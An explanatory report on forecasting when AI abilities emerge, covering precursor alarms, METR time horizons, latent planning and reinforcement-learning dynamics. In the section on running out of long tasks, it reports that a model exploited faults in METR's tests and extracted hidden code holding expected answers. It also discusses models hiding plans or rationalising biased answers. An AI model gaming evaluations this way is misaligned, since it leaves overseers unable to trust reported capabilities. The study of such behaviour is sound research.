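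A rule based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight to do as well as possible, matched the order equally well. But its median lead was 50 steps, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived. The small, early improvements in copying did not predict when the ability would arrive (the correlation was −0.03), so in this case watching the model's behaviour for early hints would not have helped.

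Howe used half the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and all 15 other runs learned to copy within it. The interval is useful, but the problem was easier than it may seem, because anyone who had seen a few of these runs could have guessed step 6,500 for all of them and been wrong by at most 900 steps.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, so copying was never useful, and the other five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

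Howe then tested the rule blind, fixing and publishing it before training new models. The forecast interval was right in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. There were no false alarms, though each test had only three runs that could have produced one.

Howe next looked for changes that would break the rule, and found them easily. Halving the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is, made the gap between precursor and ability more than twice as long. So did halving the number of examples per update. What stayed roughly constant was a proportion. In 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, so that

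step of arrival ≈ 1.19 × step of alarm

In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five runs gained the ability within the range this rule allowed. But the range was wide, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm came. If the alarm came at step 5,500, the forecast would be between steps 6,105 and 7,480, which is not much narrower than the spread of the original 30 runs. A rule that works across different training settings is therefore less precise than one made for a single set of settings.

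The most instructive test tried to make the precursor fail as a warning sign. In the first language, attending to the previous token helped a model only if the text contained repetition. Howe built another language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition. Forming the precursor therefore helped models whether or not they could ever learn to copy. In ten runs where copying was blocked, the precursor gave a false alarm every time.

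Howe fixed the rule by requiring both the precursor and some early improvement in copying. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying was possible, it predicted the order of arrival perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early improvement was useless for predicting timing in the first language, but here it helped distinguish a precursor of copying from the same head formed for another purpose.

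All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one ability in very small models. Howe registered the predictions in their own public repository, not with a third party. However, the paper reports its failed predictions at length. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

Larger models trained by other people provide some support. In saved checkpoints from three open families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, the precursor always appeared before the ability. One OLMo 2 checkpoint had the precursor but no ability to copy at all. These checkpoints can't be used to test Howe's dates, though, because they are far apart and there is only one run for each setting.

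### When nobody knows the mechanism

Howe's forecast depends on years of earlier work on induction heads. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for long-horizon planning, deception or most other abilities that worry safety researchers. A plausible guess at a precursor could be badly wrong. Even in a two-layer model whose circuit researchers understood, a small change to the language made the precursor useless on its own for forecasting.

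General measures, such as Xu's and Golwala's, don't require a known mechanism, but Howe's results with one were discouraging. In 466 earlier grokking runs, the measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tested it on new runs, it gave false alarms in runs where the model never learned the task. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe had made to training to speed up or delay grokking. In another group of runs, no measure could keep false alarms below 5%, because runs that never succeeded showed more apparent progress than those that did.

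Fine-tuning looks more promising here, since it requires examples of the task and a way to score them, but no theory of how the model does it. Snell and colleagues took their weak models from successive checkpoints of a single run, so a developer could also fine-tune early checkpoints of a large model during training to forecast what the finished one will do. If an ability would emerge at the very end of a three-month run, forecasting across a 4.3-fold increase in computation would in principle give almost ten weeks' notice, and across a 1.9-fold increase about six weeks. Howe's proportion would give about two weeks. Nobody has shown that these figures apply to a frontier model.

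Fine-tuning is harder to use for forecasting long tasks, because a few hundred examples of a successful month-long project are much harder to find than a few hundred examples of a maths problem. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. If it improves one skill and leaves the others weak, the model will still fail at the whole task, and the capability may arrive earlier than forecast.

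The easiest part of Howe's work to transfer is the use of runs in which the ability can't develop, and Howe thinks a library of such runs would be the most useful thing for developers to take from it. Developers could create these runs without knowing the mechanism if they could remove the training data that teaches the ability. This is simple for copying, where they can take out the repetition, but lessons about planning are probably spread through stories, computer code, manuals and much else. Removing all of them would produce a model that differs in many other ways, and an alarm might fail to go off because of those differences rather than because the model can't plan.

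A frontier developer also has only one full-sized run, so it would have to measure its intervals and false-alarm rates on smaller models and hope they still apply at full size. Until someone has tested whether they do, a developer has good reason to pause and run more tests after an alarm, and shouldn't skip those tests just because there was no alarm.

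## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks AI can finish

The ability to finish long tasks may have no precursor for researchers to find. A system that already does each step fairly well can finish longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes, without any new circuit or way of thinking.

Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a single mistake ruins it. As with exact-match scoring, a system that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, if its mistakes are independent. The system's 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half:

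H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Expected mistakes in 1,000 steps | 50% horizon, in steps | Chance of finishing a 1,000-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 | 90% |

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon grows steadily on a logarithmic scale. But someone who watches only the 1,000-step task sees almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise.

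*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, and so does raising it from 99.99% to 99.995%. Almost no test of single steps would detect the second gain, because the expected number of mistakes in 10,000 steps would fall only from one to a half.

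The formula also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. If a system with 99% accuracy per step catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its horizon grows from 69 steps to about 690. If it catches and repairs 99 out of 100, the horizon is about 6,900.

### Adding numbers without a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a plan. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any errors had to come from execution.

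All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best in this experiment, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still having every answer right after 15 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones that were equally accurate on a single step.

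Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when more of their earlier answers were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue text in the most likely way also continue a pattern of errors. Making models larger did not fix the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

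Self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes the next more likely, can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because their count ends at the first mistake. It matters more in real work, where a system could recover from one mistake but may fail if that mistake leads to others.

The researchers also measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then explain an 18-fold difference in length.

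The models are from 2025, and the task is far simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model can also add numbers in groups, so the single-turn test may not require a true chain of steps.

Success rates also don't always decline smoothly as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports tests of 36 combinations of model and task. A constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of them. The other eight had a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failing. If a new model raises that length, tasks just beyond the old threshold could go from almost certain failure to almost certain success in one release.

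### Measuring tasks in human time

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, several engineers attempt each task, typically about four, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there is no usable timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve of the form

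ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b·log₂ t

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants for that system. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, so it says nothing about how long the AI system itself takes.

The following estimates come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

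| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic, because a program has to be able to score them and mistakes have consequences in few of them. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. These objections matter mostly for using the horizon to draw conclusions about whole occupations, and less for comparing models on the same tasks.

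### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the formula for chains of steps to METR's data. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it has got that far. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. H works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

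This implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so most of the ratios were lower than he predicted.

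The discrepancy was large for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a number k determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The fitted k was around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Even so, k = 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, and he was puzzled that the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other models.

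The choice of curve matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed about 0.1% of the time, while one with k = 0.6 would succeed about 6% of the time. The Weibull curve, Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't show which curve is right.

A low ratio can arise even if the hazard stays constant during each task, because some tasks may be harder for AI than others that take people just as long. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of ten hours on 70% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 30%, whatever their length. Averaged over all tasks, its success rate gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

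Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could come entirely from tasks with hazards that are constant within each task but differ between tasks. It could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises, and a better fit to the same curve can't show which explanation is right.

Repeated attempts can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes should be harder, because the risk of failure is lower in the second hour of the long task than in the first. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's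 older data, the results suggested a rising hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker. In the newer data, the rise disappeared for all ten frontier models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. A rising hazard might mean that mistakes accumulate, or only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need.

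Nguyen and Fithian found strong signs that tasks differ. In 83% of cases, an AI system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve. They also found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in that range, so a small change in success rate could move it a long way. The differences between tasks, together with this imprecision, seem to explain the low ratio better than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work.

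### Three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The two would keep pace if each model failed at a constant rate throughout a task and that rate halved every seven months as new models appeared. They would also keep pace if any other curve of success rate against task length kept its shape as it moved towards longer tasks.

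METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with more tasks and new testing software. Most models' estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the trend looked steeper. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 and a half hours in February to about 12 hours in March.

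The amount of warning depends heavily on which of these rates holds. The horizon has to double 3.8 times to get from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That takes about 26 months at 207 days per doubling and 11 months at 89 days.

The rate is hard to judge, as Cotra, who works at METR, found. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, when the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. But Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact, because METR's suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

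### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a model completes four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from 28% to over 99%, at the 95% confidence level. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR treats horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

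Cheating can distort the measurement even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any earlier public model. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and that METR considered none of these values reliable. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly.

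In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks where a program can check the answer, but models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

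OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which draws on the company's internal records, reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models.

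*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that horizons on real research are far shorter than METR's chart suggests and grow much more slowly. The horizons are clearly shorter, at under four hours for 50% success compared with 16 hours on METR's chart. The growth rate is harder to establish. If the hazard is constant, OpenAI's figures imply that the horizon doubled in seven to eight months. If success rates follow METR's type of curve, with an 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one, the doubling took about four to five months. The shape of the curve for this kind of work is unknown, so the same success rates are consistent with both slow and fast growth.

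### Steady horizons and a single dangerous task

A steady trend in time horizons is some evidence against a sudden jump. If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, success on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon doubles about four and a half times. That takes about 30 months at METR's 2025 rate, and 13 months even if the horizon doubles every 89 days. If a catastrophe required a long chain of ordinary steps, and only their error rate held systems back, researchers would have time to observe several generations of models that sometimes succeed.

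The success rate on a single task can still rise much faster than the average for tasks of its length. Repeated attempts at a task mostly all succeed or all fail, so a model may be unable to do a task that its successor does every time, while the average rises by only a few points. Developers would then get their warning from similar tasks that models master earlier. If they tested only the most dangerous task, they could see failure right up to the release that does it reliably.

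The trend is also weak evidence about tasks longer than those METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again, as it does for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could let a model go from finishing tasks of a few days to finishing tasks of a few weeks.

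A new skill, such as error-checking, could also make the horizon grow faster. In the simple formula, a system that goes from catching 90% of its mistakes to catching 99% has a horizon ten times as long, even if its accuracy per step stays the same. The horizon would jump if developers added reliable error-checking all at once, but it would appear to continue the old trend if error-checking improved gradually, as accuracy has.

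Growth rates do change. In a separate investigation of Anthropic, METR found that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. With the company's unreleased models included, that interpretation no longer held, and the data showed a faster trend instead.

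Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths to find out how the hazard changes. Such tests would also give better warning than the average horizon, because they could show an agent reliably completing the first quarter of a dangerous task, and then the first half.

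## Whether planning ahead could appear without warning

The adding test that Sinha and colleagues gave to language models measured only how long the models could follow a plan. Planning means choosing what to do now based on its later consequences. A model that follows a plan reliably can still be bad at planning, just as a chess player who never makes an illegal move can still choose a move that loses the queen two moves later.

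AI agents often write out their plans as text, which developers can read. A model might also plan in its internal states without writing anything down, which researchers call latent planning. If it planned something harmful this way, its text might give no sign of it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a mild version of this from earlier experiments. When researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote explanations that rationalised it, so the answer must have influenced the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

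The most detailed evidence on whether planning grows gradually or switches on comes from small open models.

### Does the model know it will say "accountant"?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a word that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write the words in between so that they lead up to that word (backward planning).

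Being able to read a future word from a model's internal states does not show that the model is planning. The future word must also affect what the model writes before it. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so representing Austin does not affect that choice.

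English articles provide a simple test of planning ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tried this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When "a" was correct, all five chose it more than 80% of the time. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and only the largest model was right more than 80% of the time.

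The researchers then broke the models' internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that made "an" more likely. Switching off such planning features made models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made it much better, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

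This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already had part of the mechanism. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right. The smallest models seldom had any active. In another test, models completed "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller ones could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

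This simple kind of planning seems to have developed through half-working stages. Researchers could improve the weaker models' performance by amplifying the planning that was already there. But they had to know which word the model ought to be planning, and the plan reached only one word beyond the article. The evidence also comes from five finished models in one family, so it can't show how quickly the mechanism forms during training.

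### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme itself, which suggests that Haiku chose the rhyme in advance and worked backward from it to write the line.

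Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for that line's rhyme sound and turned up the features for a different one. The two largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect, because even the best model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference.

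However, the models didn't seem to prepare for the rhyme in the words leading up to it. The researchers removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply another while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning and, near its end, retrieved the rhyme sound from the earlier text. Occasionally a larger model did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

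Maar and colleagues studied 23 models in four families and reached a very different conclusion. They averaged a model's internal states at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the model's internal state at a single position in a new poem. One model had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

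To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written for rhyming couplets, deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that latent planning is universal in language models with 1 billion or more parameters.

The disagreement is partly about how strong the evidence has to be. Doing better than chance is weak evidence of planning, because the two lines of a couplet usually share a subject, which may favour some endings even without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test measures whether the steered line leads to the new rhyme better than an ordinary line does. Planning in couplets was already present at 1 billion parameters by the weaker standard, but had hardly begun at 14 billion by the stricter one.

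### Information that a model has but doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) contains the result that looks most like a switch. Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, focusing on the line break between the two lines of a couplet.

They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal state at the line break. The larger the model, the more accurate this was compared with reading the state one token later. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

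They then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but never in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models. The replacement had almost no effect in any Qwen or Llama model. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, although the largest of them also carried information about the rhyme at the line break.

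The information therefore increased gradually with scale, but its effect went from zero to large between two neighbouring sizes of Gemma. Used as an alarm, the probe would have given false alarms for the largest Qwen and Llama models, as a precursor of copying did for Howe.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads. Transplanting the output of the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but transplanting all five changed the rhyme 46% of the time. This fits the pattern of abrupt learning in small models, where a circuit does little until its last part is in place.

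The study used only five pairs of poems, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%. A second method, with much more data, found the same difference between the three largest models. The switch may also matter less than it seems, because smaller models can rhyme without it. Ma and Rui looked only at the final rhyme, so they didn't test whether Gemma's earlier words prepared for it.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's states share with the states behind its later output. The states carried information well beyond the next token in tasks that need a longer plan, but mostly about the next token where only local grammar mattered. They also kept information about correct answers that the model didn't give. These measurements don't show that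 the model used the information, but they suggest that a model with no visible plan on an easy test may still plan on a harder one.

### A game-playing agent that learned to plan

An agent can also learn to plan when nobody has built planning into it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. It was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate simulator for trying out moves.

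Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent formed plans, evaluated them, and acted on them. They trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked.

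To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's internal state to represent the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With random changes of similar size, it did so in about 30%. Making it push a box along the long route worked less often, in 56–81% of cases.

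The agent also performed better when it had to wait before moving. In some levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later. The longer the corridor, the more waiting steps the agent needed to solve most of these levels, as one would expect if it was searching backwards from the far end.

The researchers also tested checkpoints from every million moves of the first 50 million in training. The better the probes could read a plan from a checkpoint, the more extra puzzles the agent solved when it had time to wait. The agent benefited reliably from waiting only once its plans were well formed. A developer watching for internal plans would therefore have been tracking the right sign of this ability, though the correlation doesn't show how much earlier the plans appeared than the benefit.

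Sokoban was unusually well suited to looking for plans inside a network, because the researchers could guess that a plan would consist of moves on squares, and the network's internal layout matched the board. A language agent running a software project has no equivalent of the board, so it is much harder to guess which concepts to look for.

### Models can simulate further than they can plan

A model might plan badly because it doesn't understand what its actions do. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) try to test understanding and planning separately by describing a simple grid world entirely in text, including every rule and the position of every object. In one task, the model receives a list of moves and has to say where they lead. In another, it has to find the moves that reach a target. The latest version of the benchmark covers seven models, and the table shows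 the four strongest.

| Model | Correct prediction after 26 or more moves | Success when the plan needs 21–30 moves | Success when it needs more than 30 | Plan length at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 60% | 36% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 48% | 22% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 45% | 13% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 8% | 6% | about 9 |

The two Claude models wrote out their steps, which helps explain the failures. They proposed an L-shaped route to the target, checked it for obstacles, shifted it by a row or column if it was blocked, and took the first clear route they found. When this method worked, the route was close to the shortest possible, but it could fail completely if the only way through first led away from the target.

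The models also had to break missions into subgoals, such as opening a door or picking up a key. On missions that needed at least ten subgoals, none of the seven models produced a list that worked as written. When a program filled in missing steps, the same lists succeeded 53–72% of the time. The models mostly understood the mission but left out steps such as opening a door on the way.

Planning success also falls more steeply with length than it would if every move had the same chance of failure. Opus 4.6 found 93% of plans that needed 11–15 moves but only 22% of those that needed more than 30. The benchmark's representative lengths for these groups are 13 and 37 moves, so the plans became less than three times as long. At a constant failure rate per move, they would have to become about 20 times as long for success to fall that far.

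If the curve keeps this shape as models improve, success on a plan of fixed length would rise from 22% to 93% while the planning horizon doubles about one and a half times. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, that rise would take more than four doublings. Steady growth in planning horizons could therefore give much less warning than it would with a constant chance of failure.

These figures warrant some caution because the two tasks used different levels, and longer plans tended to come from larger grids with fewer easy routes. The researchers also left extended reasoning at its default setting, so more thinking time might have lengthened the models' planning horizons.

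### Is step-by-step reasoning enough?

Some researchers think better reasoning will never produce planning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, one that always takes the step that looks best now. They prove that in some environments such a policy gets no reward even though another policy could get an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several partial plans doesn't help if the policy still ranks them by how good each step looks. In some environments where all such policies fail, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

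The experiments used questions that a model answers by following links through a database of facts. Some first steps looked good but led nowhere useful. The greedy method chose these steps 56% of the time, while a version that looked ahead chose them 24% of the time. After a first mistake, the greedy method recovered in 5% of cases and the version that looked ahead recovered in 22%.

The proofs are correct about policies whose scores ignore the future, but a policy's scores can also account for the future. A chess program with a perfect evaluation of every position could play perfectly by choosing the highest-scoring move each time. A model can also look ahead in its written reasoning by describing several possible futures and comparing them. The argument therefore shows that reasoning isn't automatically planning, but leaves open whether it can become planning. The experiments also used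 older models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues' method, FLARE, simulates possible futures, scores them, and uses the scores to choose the next step. On one set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE without any retraining answered 74% correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step. A better search procedure can therefore improve planning with an existing model, and tests of the model alone would miss the improvement. Researchers could also use such a procedure to study in advance what a weak model would do if it planned better.

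In a text game about household tasks, an agent using a search procedure called FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time without a search procedure, so training may be able to build much of the ability that FLARE provides into the model itself.

### How reinforcement learning could hide an approaching ability

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan than ordinary training on text does. In text training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake.

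This kind of training can also make an ability seem to arrive suddenly. Suppose a model chooses between two actions, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. The probability q of choosing it depends on an adjustable number θ through the sigmoid function,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average reward is simply q. Training by gradient ascent changes θ in proportion to how much the average reward would rise, which is q(1 − q). Since q also changes by q(1 − q) for each unit of θ, the two factors multiply:

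dq/dt = q²(1 − q)²

where t is training time in arbitrary units. When q is small, progress is very slow for two reasons: the model rarely tries the right action, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from, and each change in θ barely moves q. As long as q stays small, the solution is approximately

q(t) = q₀ / (1 − q₀t)

where q₀ is the starting probability. The table gives the exact solution when q₀ is 0.001.

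| Training time | Chance of the right action (q) | 1/q | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 501 | 0.2% | 500 | 18% |
| 905 | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 | over 99% |
| 1,013 | 50% | 2 | over 99% |
| 1,026 | 90% | 1.1 | over 99% |

The probability of success takes the first half of the period to double from 0.1% to 0.2%, and less than 3% of the period to rise from 10% to 90%. A developer who ran 100 attempts at the halfway point would probably see no successes.

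If the model could learn from examples of the right action, as it does in ordinary training on text, it would not have to find that action by chance. The same calculation would then give dq/dt = q(1 − q)², and q would rise from 0.1% to 50% in about 8 units of time instead of 1,013.

A small difference in the starting model can also determine whether an ability appears at all. In a run of 800 units, a model that starts at 0.1% ends at about 0.5%, which would count as failure on most tests, while one that starts at 0.2% ends above 99%. If a developer's next model were only slightly better before reinforcement learning, an ability could go from apparently absent to almost perfect between two releases.

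### The straight line in 1/q

The change is still predictable, because 1/q falls in almost a straight line from 1,000 towards zero. Someone who measured 1/q at the start and halfway through could extend the line and forecast a jump at about 1,000. The log-likelihood would be less useful to plot, because it curves upwards and most of its rise also comes late.

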